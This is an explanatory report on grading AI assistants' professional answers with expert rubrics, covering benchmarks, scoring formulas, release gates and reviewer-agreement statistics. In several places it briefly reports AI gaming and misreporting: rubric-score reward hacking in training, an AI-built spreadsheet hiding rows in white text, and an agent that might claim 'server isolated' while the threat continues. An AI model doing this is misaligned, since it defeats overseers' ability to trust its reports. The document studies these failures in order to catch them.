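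An answer could explain the right to film the police well and still miss the procedural argument that might get the case dismissed.

PRBench's other legal categories cover uncertainty, practical usefulness, extra insight, following instructions, and risk and ethics. Risk and ethics includes warning users about the limits of the advice and respecting the rules on who may practise law.

In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 models led on the 250 hardest legal questions, where the best score was 0.37 out of 1. GPT-5 also led on legal accuracy and beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on procedure, but the Grok model was far ahead on risk and ethics. The differences were even larger on some narrow topics. GPT-5 scored 0.64 on corporate and international tax law criteria and Grok 4 scored 0.16, which would tell a tax practice choosing between them more than the overall scores would.

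Web search had mixed effects on scores for the hard legal questions. It raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 0.352 to 0.398 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying on what they found instead of giving a coherent answer. They designed the questions to be answerable without search, so these results are weak evidence of how search affects answers about recent changes in the law.

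*LexRubric* applies a similar approach to Chinese law. It contains 649 tasks, 473 from legal consultations and 176 in the style of the judicial examination. About two thirds of its 12,337 criteria assess legal accuracy or reasoning. The rest cover completeness, clarity, compliance with the task, and ethics and safety.

Its experts agreed in advance on standards for eight recurring situations. One standard covers how much an answer should explain, depending on whether the user is a lawyer or a layperson. Another covers requests to abuse legal procedure, which the answer should refuse, though it may suggest a lawful alternative. The standards help keep criteria consistent when different experts write them.

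In one consultation, a friend with romantic feelings for the user had repeatedly sent them money, without agreeing on interest or repayment, and later sued to recover it as a loan. The criteria include:

- +7 for citing the relevant interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court and explaining that transfer records alone do not prove a loan
- +6 for naming at least three facts that help the user, such as the lack of a written IOU
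- −8 for accepting without question that the two had agreed on a loan
- −6 for advising the user to admit to a loan in return for less interest or payment in instalments

Following the advice in the last criterion would give up the user's main defence. The advice sounds like a sensible compromise, so a layperson might well prefer an answer that included it.

In June 2026, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview led the 18 models that *LexRubric* tested, with about 75% each. As in medicine, both did better on presentation than on substance, scoring above 92% on clarity and structure but below 70% on legal accuracy. Kimi K2.6 scored only 42.6% on ethics and safety, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 72.7%, despite a lower overall score.

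Most of the strong models also did better on examination questions than on consultations. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 81.6% on examination questions and 72.8% on consultations. An examiner supplies the relevant facts, while a client may include irrelevant ones and leave out a decisive one, such as a date. A law firm that tested its AI assistant only on examination questions could therefore overestimate it.

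GPT-5.2 scored 37.8% on legal accuracy, the lowest of any general-purpose model in that test, although its predecessor GPT-5 had led the same category in PRBench. The two tests also differ in language, questions and grading, so the difference in legal systems may not fully explain the contrast. Still, an assistant that scores well on Chinese or US law may not do as well on an Ontario firm's questions.

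### Finance

PRBench has separate finance categories for financial accuracy and "process transparency and auditability". To do well in the second, an answer must show enough formulas, reasoning steps or sources for another professional to reproduce or challenge it. This matters because a figure that nobody can trace may be as harmful as a wrong one, since a colleague can't check it before the company acts on it. A third finance category covers financial risks and regulatory duties.

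The liquidity question from the previous section shows how these work. A bank wants to keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum after a shock in the bond market. The ratio is:

*liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress*

The rubric gives 10 points for stating this formula correctly and another 7, in the transparency category, for explaining whether each proposed step raises the liquid assets or reduces the outflows.

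Suppose the bank has $120 million in liquid assets and expects outflows of $100 million, a ratio of 120%. Adding $10 million in liquid assets would raise the ratio to 130%, while cutting outflows by $10 million would raise it to about 133%. If the answer contained only a promise to "strengthen the ratio," the treasurer could not check either calculation.

Other criteria in the same rubric test whether the answer covers what could go wrong. An answer earns seven points for stating at least five assumptions, such as the size of the bank's credit lines and which currencies it needs. It earns six more for naming at least two cut-off times, such as when the central bank's payment system closes, because a funding plan with correct arithmetic can still fail if the money arrives too late.

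GPT-5 models also led on finance in November 2025, with a best score of 0.51 on all the questions and 0.39 on the 300 hardest. Akyürek and colleagues found that models in both fields tended to be better at following instructions and giving practical help than at showing their work and getting the substance right. This is a problem in finance, where a confidently worded list of next steps may rest on a figure the reader can't verify.

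Such scores date quickly. In April 2026, *Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, gave GPT-5.4 84.65% on its finance tasks. Its tasks and rubrics differ from PRBench's, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure progress.

Reviewers who grade spreadsheets also care about traceability. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a financial model can fail outright for using an improper data source, the wrong fiscal period, or fixed numbers with no formulas behind them. One AI-built spreadsheet imitated a standard spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows, in white text with missing labels. An automated check of the final figures might have missed this, but an analyst updating the spreadsheet would soon have had trouble.

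### Compliance

Compliance answers tend to go wrong on details that a general accuracy rating can hide. An answer may cite a rule for another type of institution, rely on an old version of a rule, count a deadline from the wrong day, or fail to say that someone must act at once.

*FinRegQA-EU* (2026) compares answers about EU financial regulation with official answers from the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority. An automated grader rates each answer from one to five for accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality. An accuracy rating of three means the answer is partly correct but one substantive claim is wrong or unsupported.

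On this scale, the assistant's answer to the SAR question would probably get a three for accuracy and full marks for staying on topic, and might do well on citation. An officer who saw only the average score could think the answer was good enough to use.

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a Chinese finance benchmark, scores regulatory fidelity and precise terminology separately, each from zero to five. The assistant's answer would score well on terminology because its terms are all correct. Precise terms matter in a document for a regulator, but a bank shouldn't let points for terminology make up for a wrong deadline.

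Both benchmarks compare answers with a reference answer. That suits questions like the SAR one, where the regulation supplies the numbers, but it works less well when compliance depends on judging the facts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) covers this harder task by comparing models' assessments of whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act against those of legal experts. Experts may reasonably differ on such questions, so an organisation needs to know how far they agree before it treats one expert's view as correct.

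The bank's rubric is more detailed than these general scales. C1 and C2 test when each deadline starts and how long it lasts. The expert has to update both criteria whenever the rule changes. C4 tests escalation and N1 tests confidentiality. The rubric has no criterion for scope because every user works at the same US bank. If the bank belonged to a group that also ran a casino, the expert would need a critical criterion requiring the answer to apply the rule for the user's own business.

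Some compliance questions also need a criterion that checks whether the answer refers the decision to a person. Suppose the officer had asked whether the bank detected the suspicious facts on Monday, when software flagged a payment, or on Thursday, when an analyst reviewed it. A good answer could explain why the date matters, but it would refer the decision to the officer responsible for SARs.

### Security

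Security answers can do harm by misjudging an incident's severity, claiming more than the evidence shows, or recommending a fix that makes things worse. A hypothetical incident at the same bank illustrates all three.

At 2 a.m., an unknown script runs on a payments server under an administrator's account. The security team gives the assistant the alert and the server's logs. The assistant replies that attackers have stolen customer data, rates the incident critical and tells the team to wipe the server immediately. The logs record the script but show no sign of data leaving the network. Wiping the server would interrupt payments and destroy the evidence of what the script did.

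A senior analyst might write the following rubric, assuming the bank rates incidents low, medium, high or critical and reserves "critical" for confirmed data theft or a stopped service.

| Criterion | Weight | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer rates the incident as high. | +8 | No |
| The answer gives the use of an administrator's account as a reason for the rating. | +5 | No |
| The answer identifies the log entry that shows the script running. | +5 | No |
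| The answer recommends isolating the server from the network. | +9 | Yes |
| The answer recommends moving payments to the backup server. | +6 | No |
| The answer states that attackers have stolen data. | −8 | Yes |
| The answer recommends wiping the server before anyone has copied its disk and memory. | −10 | Yes |

The first criterion is not critical because if the rating were one level too high, the team would mainly lose some sleep. A rating of "low" would be much worse, since an intruder could go on working until morning. The analyst could add a critical negative criterion for that error. Frequent exaggeration is also harmful because analysts who receive too many false emergencies may start to ignore them.

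The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each software flaw a base score from 0 to 10, but that score doesn't account for the machine the flaw is on. A 9.8 flaw on an isolated test computer may be less urgent than a 7.5 flaw on a public payments server. A rubric that only checks whether the assistant quoted the right base score doesn't test whether it judged the urgency correctly.

Reviewers need the logs to check the claim of stolen data, just as physicians need the patient's record to check a medical answer. In PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record, for instance by saying a patient was not taking an acid-reducing drug that the record listed. A reviewer who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt that statement. A model could easily misreport a log file thousands of lines long in the same way.

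If the assistant can act on the network as well as give advice, the rubric should also test whether it carried out the action. PhysicianBench checks whether the order is in the record system, and a security team could check whether the server is still connected. Otherwise the assistant might pass by reporting "server isolated" while the script keeps running.

### Who is qualified to grade

Requirements for the experts differ between these rubrics. LexRubric used legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed China's national legal qualification examination. In ClinConsensus, 80 of the 135 physicians who answered cases or graded answers were residents (doctors still in specialist training).

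PhysicianBench used consultations that specialists had already answered, and 11 physicians, most of them in general internal medicine, checked that the tasks and checkpoints matched those answers. This seems a sensible use of scarce expertise, because checking a specific criterion takes less specialist knowledge than writing it.

The table suggests where an organisation might start in each field.

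| Field | Critical errors | Typical criteria | Who can grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Missed emergency; dangerous drug or dose | Gives warning signs; asks for missing facts; states uncertainty; arranges follow-up | Physician who treats the condition; pharmacist for drug questions |
| Law | Wrong jurisdiction; outdated law; missed deadline | States the governing law; applies it to the facts; gives the next procedural step | Lawyer qualified in the jurisdiction and familiar with the topic |
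| Finance | Material wrong figure; wrong period or source; undisclosed major risk | Shows formulas and assumptions; cites data; names risks | Accountant or analyst with experience of the task |
| Compliance | Wrong rule or scope; late filing; forbidden disclosure | States the start and length of deadlines; cites the rule; says when to escalate | Compliance officer or lawyer who works with the rule |
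| Security | Serious threat rated low; invented evidence; destructive repair | Justifies severity; ties claims to logs; gives safe steps in a workable order | Incident analyst or engineer with access to the logs |

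## From marks to a score and a release decision

After a reviewer has marked every criterion, the bank still has to decide whether this version of the assistant is better than the last one and whether officers can safely use it. An average score helps with the comparison but is a poor guide to safety.

### Two scoring formulas

PRBench scores each answer with a formula that it takes from HealthBench:

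*score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights*

Meeting a negative criterion subtracts points, so an answer can score below zero. A reply to the SAR question that met no positive criterion and suggested telling the customer about the report would get −10 ÷ 30, or −0.33.

For a model's overall score, Akyürek and colleagues average its scores on all the questions and then replace a negative average with zero. Suppose nine answers score 0.80 and a tenth scores −0.33. The average is 0.69. Replacing the negative score with zero before averaging would give 0.72 and count the harmful answer the same as a blank one. Every question has equal weight in the average, however many criteria it has, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains when describing HealthBench's scoring.

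PRBench's second formula, min-normalised scoring, takes account of the lowest possible result:

*min-normalised score = (points earned − lowest possible points) ÷ (highest possible points − lowest possible points)*

On the SAR rubric, points can range from −10 to 30, so an answer with 22 points gets 32 ÷ 40, or 0.80.

Akyürek and colleagues use this formula to compare models by category, because some questions have only negative criteria in a given category. If the bank wanted a separate confidentiality score for the SAR question, the only relevant criterion would be N1, and the usual formula would divide by zero. The min-normalised score would be 1 for an answer that kept the report secret and 0 for one that didn't.

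The second formula also makes the score less sensitive to how the expert words a criterion. If the expert replaced N1 with a criterion worth +10 for *not* suggesting that the bank tell the customer, the usual score for the same 22-point answer would rise from 0.73 to 0.80. Its min-normalised score would be 0.80 with either wording.

The drawback is that "I don't know" scores 0.25 instead of zero, so the usual formula is better for whole answers. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

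### Three answers and a gate

Suppose three versions of the assistant answer the SAR question. Answer A gets everything right except the 60-day limit. Answer B meets every positive criterion but also suggests asking the customer about the transactions and telling them about the report. Answer C gives only the two time limits, both correctly.

| Answer | Criteria met | Points | Usual score | Min-normalised score | Critical failure |
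|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C1, C3, C4, C5 | 22 | 0.73 | 0.80 | C2 |
| B | C1 to C5, and N1 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.75 | N1 |
| C | C1, C2 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.70 | None |

Answer C has the lowest score under both formulas, but it is the only answer an officer could follow without risking a violation. The bank therefore needs a gate, a rule that fails any answer that does not meet every critical criterion, regardless of its total score, and only C passes it.

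Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's kind of scoring "compensatory" because strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another. Giving safety a higher weight doesn't prevent this. The rubric in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) has seven parts, and medical safety and numerical accuracy each count 1.25 times as much as each of the other five. An answer with no points for safety and full marks elsewhere would still score 83%. The researchers therefore record critical failures separately.

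*GAPS* sorts errors into four levels of harm as part of its scoring. An answer with even one error at the highest level, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, fails regardless of its other points.

PhysicianBench is stricter still, since a model completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of the cases while failing only about 9% of the checkpoints. Requiring every checkpoint makes sense for work in a patient's record, where a task with a missing order is unfinished. On the bank's rubric, the same requirement would fail answer C for leaving out a citation, and the bank couldn't tell that failure from a missed deadline.

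A gate can only catch errors that a criterion covers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and checked whether the rubric had a relevant criterion. The rubric had none for 72% of the questions with a wrong dose and 88% of those with a wrong threshold. A criterion has to name the exact number to catch such an error, and an expert can't list every number an answer might get wrong. Likewise, an answer that misstated the minimum transaction amount for a report would pass the bank's rubric, because no criterion mentions that amount.

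One way to find such errors is to check the facts separately. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers to real questions about pancreatic cancer. Two AI models with web search checked each factual claim, and the paper reports both the rubric score and the share of answers with at least one factual error. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models.

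### Testing the weights

Weights are partly arbitrary. The expert gave C2 a weight of 8, but 9 or 10 would also have fitted its severity level. A simple test is to try every combination of weights that the levels allow and see whether the ranking changes.

Since A and C both meet C1, their order depends only on whether C2 is worth more than C3, C4 and C5 together. PRBench's levels allow 8 to 10 points for C2, 4 to 7 each for C3 and C4, and 1 to 3 for C5. Of the 144 possible combinations, A scores higher in 139, C scores higher in one, and the two tie in four. The order of A and B is much less certain. It depends only on whether C2 or N1 has the larger weight, and of the nine possible pairs of weights, A scores higher in three, B scores higher in three, and the two tie in three.

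The bank should therefore ignore the small difference between A and B. The difference between A and C is stable, but the unsafe answer scores higher. Adjusting the weights within their levels would almost never correct the order, so the bank needs a gate even if its experts choose the weights carefully.

The same test can be used to compare two versions of the assistant. Software can draw new weights at random within each level, recalculate both averages, and repeat this a thousand times. If the new version leads in 980 of the draws, the choice of weights hardly matters. If it leads in 600, the bank shouldn't choose between the versions on this score alone.

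Randomly changing individual weights can make a ranking look more secure than it is, because the changes partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. Experts may overvalue a whole category, such as citations, so it is also worth halving and doubling each category's weights in turn.

### Longer answers and higher scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges that HealthBench can favour long answers, and that developers could raise scores by lengthening answers without making a model safer or more useful.

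Length alone doesn't produce a high score, though. In PRBench's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers, nearly twice as long as the highest-scoring ones. In finance, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests why the evidence on answer length can look contradictory. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But a group of answers averaging about 230 characters and another averaging about 520 had almost equal mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The researchers' explanation is that an answer covering more of the criteria is usually both longer and better, while wordiness alone does not raise the score. These answers were only a few sentences long, so the finding may not apply to page-long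 advice.

The problem gets worse when developers use the score as a target. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to earn high rubric scores on medical questions. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded an answer for containing something. Three AI graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

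Most banks won't train their own model, but maintainers who keep rewriting the system prompt until the score rises could produce the same effect on a smaller scale.

OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length. It ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much the score rises with each extra character, and it subtracts that amount for text beyond 2,000 characters:

*adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)*

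The value of *c* depends on the benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 100, the penalty for every extra 500 characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult questions. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

This adjustment can reverse a ranking. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B scored 41.87 points on HealthBench Hard before adjustment, ahead of two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol (38.59) and Claude Opus 5 (38.29). After adjustment, KMed-31B fell to 25.25 and Claude Opus 5 to 31.97, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 41.21. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

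The developers also compared two ways of scoring answers during training. In one run, an automated grader marked each criterion and software added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. Adding up the weights led to a higher unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard (56.19 against 50.50), but it made the answers about twice as long and led to a much lower adjusted score (3.82 against 31.94). Switching to a single overall mark would have a serious drawback for a bank, because it would mean going back to a holistic rubric.

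Length adjustment penalises a useful warning as much as padding of the same length, and it fails at extreme lengths. On HealthBench Hard, a nearly blank reply that met no criteria would gain almost 16 points. A bank that uses this method should estimate *c* from its own assistant's short and long answers. It should also report the unadjusted score and average length, as OpenAI does. A gate needs no length adjustment, because extra text can't make up for a critical failure.

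### Which questions to grade before release

The bank should test three kinds of questions and report the results separately.

**Common questions** show what officers will usually experience. The bank can draw these at random from questions they have already asked.

Experts should write or choose the **rare but dangerous questions**, because a random sample can miss them. If one question in 1,000 is about money laundering that is still in progress, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

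**Adversarial questions** push the assistant towards a wrong or harmful answer. *GAPS* reduces the work of writing them by turning an ordinary question into harder versions, with vague wording, irrelevant details or a false premise, and keeping the same rubric. For example, an officer might ask, "Since we get 90 days when there's no suspect, what's the last day we can file?" The correct deadlines haven't changed, so C1 and C2 still apply.

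A combined average depends heavily on the mix of questions. On HealthBench Professional, KMed-31B scored 61.32 on good-faith questions and 30.75 on adversarial ones. Its overall score of 50.20 implies that about 36% of the questions were adversarial. If 10% had been adversarial, the model would have scored about 58.

OpenAI also measures factual errors separately for typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It warns that these error rates do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use. To estimate that, the bank would need a random sample of live answers.

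### How many questions are enough

Suppose reviewers find no critical failures in 300 answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, which is approximately:

*upper limit = 3 ÷ n*

For 300 clean answers, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

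| Answers with no critical failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

If officers ask 2,000 questions a month and 1% of the answers are unsafe, they would get 20 unsafe answers a month. That may be tolerable for a tool that helps people find a regulation, but not for one whose deadlines go straight into a calendar.

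The limit applies only to questions like those in the sample, so a clean result on 300 common questions is weak evidence about adversarial ones. The answers must also be independent, which rules out some tempting ways to enlarge the sample.

Counting criteria instead of answers can make the limit look too low, because marks on the same answer often share a cause. With six criteria each, 300 answers produce 1,800 marks, and 3 ÷ 1,800 would put the limit below 0.2%. But if retrieval misses the regulation, the assistant may fail C1, C2 and C4 together. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) similarly warn in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that one error can lower several ratings, so they ask reviewers to record the error once and note which ratings it affects.

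The PhysicianBench results show this clustering. Cases have an average of 6.7 checkpoints. If Claude Fable 5.1's failures had been independent across checkpoints, it would have completed about 52% of the cases. It completed 62% because its failures were concentrated in fewer cases. The other leading models that *InclusionMed* tested show the same pattern.

Repeating a question doesn't add an independent case either. *InclusionMed* collected eight answers per question from each model on HealthBench Professional, which made 4,200 grades per model from only 525 questions. Repeats show whether a model answers the same question consistently. The bank should average their scores within each question before averaging across questions, and do the same for reworded versions of a question.

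### The release decision

The bank should write down its release rule before anyone grades an answer. Otherwise a team that hoped for 0.75 and got 0.71 will find reasons why 0.70 was always enough. Suppose the bank sets these conditions:

- The average score on common questions is at least 0.75.
- No answer in any set has a critical failure.
- Reviewers grade 300 common, 100 dangerous and 60 adversarial questions.

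The third condition fixes the number of questions so that the bank cannot meet the second simply by testing less. If the true rate of critical failures were 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one would be 26% with 300 questions and 95% with 3,000.

Here are invented results for a new version of the assistant:

| Question set | Answers | Average score | Critical failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
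| Common | 300 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Rare but dangerous | 100 | 0.72 | 2 | 6.2% |
| Adversarial | 60 | 0.66 | 0 | 4.9% |

Across all 460 answers, the average score is 0.77 and two answers (0.4%) have a critical failure. The separate results show that both failures occurred on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, and the rule blocks the release until maintainers have found and repaired the cause. A manager who saw only the overall figures might approve the release.

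Grading sometimes reveals that the rule or the rubric was wrong. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the original marks, regrading every affected answer under the new rules, and testing the revised rubric on answers that nobody has scored. If the bank regraded only the two failed answers, it could keep rewriting the criteria until those answers passed.

The upper limits also assume that reviewers notice every critical failure. If they catch only 80%, finding none in 300 answers gives an upper limit of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

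## Measuring agreement between reviewers

The bank's upper limits on unsafe answers depend on reviewers noticing the failures. The bank can check this by having two reviewers mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks. If one passes an answer on the 60-day limit and the other fails it, either one of them is wrong or the criterion is unclear. Matching marks are reassuring, but both reviewers may have made the same mistake.

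### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two compliance officers each mark 100 answers on C2, the criterion for the 60-day limit.

| | Second reviewer: met | Second reviewer: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: met | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First reviewer: not met | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that get the same mark from both, here 80 + 5 out of 100, or 85%. It is easy to understand, but two people who mark "met" most of the time will often agree even if they mark at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

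*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To find chance agreement, imagine that each reviewer gives out their usual proportion of "met" marks at random:

*chance agreement = 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812*

*kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31*

### Why rare failures lower kappa

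Suppose the same officers mark 100 answers from a much worse version of the assistant. Both say "met" for 45 answers and "not met" for 40, and they disagree on the other 15, split 8 and 7 as before. Agreement is still 85%, but kappa is 0.70.

The reviewers disagreed 15 times in both sets. Random marking would produce about 22 disagreements in the first set and about 50 in the second, so kappa is much higher in the second. Kappa can therefore fall as an assistant improves and failures become rare, even if the reviewers are as careful as ever.

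In 2008 the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to this imbalance. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no marks:

*chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × q × (1 − q)*

Here *q* is the average proportion of "met" marks from the two reviewers. In the first set, *q* is 0.875, so chance agreement is only 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81.

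| | Failures rare | Failures common |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say met | 80 | 45 |
| Both say not met | 5 | 40 |
| They disagree | 15 | 15 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

AC1 is based on the assumption that reviewers guess only when an answer is hard to judge. Under this assumption, if most answers clearly meet the criterion, most of the agreement on them is real, and kappa corrects too much for chance. The assumption is reasonable for two officers who read every answer carefully.

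Still, the low kappa points to a real problem. In the first set, 20 answers got a fail from at least one officer, but only five of them got a fail from both. In the second set, 55 answers got a fail from at least one officer, and 40 of them got a fail from both. On the first set, then, the officers agree well on which answers are acceptable but poorly on which ones break the rule. A bank that blocks releases over a single critical failure needs them to agree on which answers break the rule.

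### When AC1 is too generous

AC1 can be very high even when reviewers miss the same failures. Suppose five of 100 answers misstate the 60-day limit in wording that is easy to misread. The first reviewer catches one, the second catches a different one, and both pass the other three. They agree on 98 answers, so AC1 is 0.98. Kappa is −0.01 because they never agreed on a failure. Two reviewers who marked every answer "met" without reading it would have an AC1 of 1.

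Kappa also has problems when almost all answers receive the same rating. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators graded 120 answers about complications of removing wisdom teeth. They agreed on every answer's diagnosis, but kappa could not be calculated because all the answers fell into one category. Both also flagged the same single answer as potentially harmful. If one of them had missed it, agreement would still have been 99.2%, but kappa would have been zero. When failures are this rare, the number of answers each reviewer failed is more informative than either coefficient.

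Those numbers also give a rough estimate of how many failures both reviewers missed. In the first set of 100 answers, the second reviewer failed 13, and the first reviewer had caught five of those, or 38%. If every "not met" mark was correct and the two reviewers missed failures independently, there were about 31 failures, and both reviewers missed about 11 of them. The actual number missed could be lower, because some of the disputed marks are probably wrong, or higher, because the same plausible wording may have misled both reviewers.

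### Rating scales and larger groups

Ordinary kappa treats any two different marks as complete disagreement. On a four-point scale, that makes "agree" against "strongly agree" as bad as "strongly disagree" against "strongly agree". Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

*weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)*

With the common quadratic weights, a gap of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9. The weights affect the result, so a report has to state them. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

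Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement and subtracts the result from 1. It works with any number of reviewers and with categories, ordered scales or numerical scores. It allows for missing marks, which is useful if six officers share the grading and no two mark exactly the same answers. Like kappa, it falls when failures are rare. For the two sets of marks above, alpha is 0.32 and 0.70.

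The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers:

*intraclass correlation = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between reviewers + remaining variance)*

This is the "absolute agreement" form, which is lower when some reviewers are stricter than others. The "consistency" form leaves out the variance between reviewers, so it doesn't fall when one reviewer always scores lower than a colleague.

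Researchers also have to say whether the figure describes one reviewer's score or the average of several, because averages are more reliable. If the figure for a single reviewer is *r*, the figure for the average of *k* reviewers is:

*k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* (Kapoor, Garg and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists rated the clarity of AI answers to patients' questions. The intraclass correlation was 0.696 for a single radiologist and 0.873 for the average of three. If only one officer at the bank will grade each answer, the single-reviewer figure is the relevant one.

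| Statistic | Suitable data |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any categories, alongside another statistic |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers; unordered categories, such as met or not met |
| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers; an ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more reviewers; almost any kind of mark, including incomplete sets |
| AC1 | Two or more reviewers; unordered categories, especially when one is much more common |
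| AC2 | Two or more reviewers; an ordered scale with the same imbalance |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more reviewers; numerical scores |

### Published values

Agreement figures from different studies of AI answers vary widely, partly because the studies measured different things. Two of the main studies are in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no marks by 186 physicians. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for medical AI, had 20 clinicians rate answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The table compares these two studies with those from earlier sections.

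| Source | What the reviewers marked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues (PRBench) | Yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.589 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Yes-or-no criteria | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| Cornelisse and colleagues (OMNI) | Ten domains on a four-point scale | Exact agreement 30.8% to 53.4%; AC2 0.49 to 0.80 |
| Bedi and colleagues (MedHELM) | Average of three five-point ratings | Intraclass correlation 0.43 |
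| Krumdick and colleagues (FrontierFinance) | Total scores for whole financial models | Pearson correlation 0.986 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that finance graders agree more than twice as well as clinicians.

The PRBench agreement figure is the closest to the bank's situation. Two experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, and Akyürek and colleagues pooled all the marks. This figure is separate from the experts' 93.9% approval of the criteria.

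HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as "met" 77% of the time, and most cases had only two graders. Those figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.36 and an AC1 of roughly 0.65. The kappa is well below PRBench's, possibly because HealthBench's physicians applied 34 general criteria to thousands of different answers, while PRBench's criteria were specific to each question. But the two studies also covered different fields and used different reviewers, so the comparison can't show that specific criteria caused PRBench's higher agreement.

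OMNI's exact agreement looks poor because reviewers had five options: four points on a scale and "not applicable". When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the scale into "agree" and "disagree", agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly reviewers felt rather than whether they approved. That is probably right, although agreement would rise somewhat with fewer options even if reviewers marked at random.

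They chose AC2 because it is less affected when most ratings are favourable. It gives nearly full credit for ratings one step apart, which helps explain how a group could have low exact agreement and a respectable AC2. It also leaves out "not applicable" ratings, so it doesn't count disagreements over whether a domain applied.

MedHELM's agreement figure of 0.43 is an average over pairs of clinicians, on a sample of only 56 answers. It overstates how closely individual clinicians agreed, because it measures the reliability of two clinicians' averaged scores. The equivalent figure for one clinician's scores is about 0.27. Bedi and colleagues also put each clinician's scores on a common scale before comparing them, which removed any difference in strictness.

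Agreement can vary widely even within one study. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three evaluators rated answers from several AI systems. Kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.81 depending on the system and the quality they were rating, a spread that a single figure for the study would have hidden.

### Two misleadingly high results

The FrontierFinance graders' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.986, which means they rose and fell together almost perfectly. The graders may still have given different scores, because a constant difference between them doesn't affect the correlation. For example, if one of the bank's reviewers always scores answers 0.10 lower than the other, their correlation is 1. But if their average scores for a new version of the assistant are 0.70 and 0.80, and the release threshold is 0.75, the version fails with the first reviewer and passes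 with the second.

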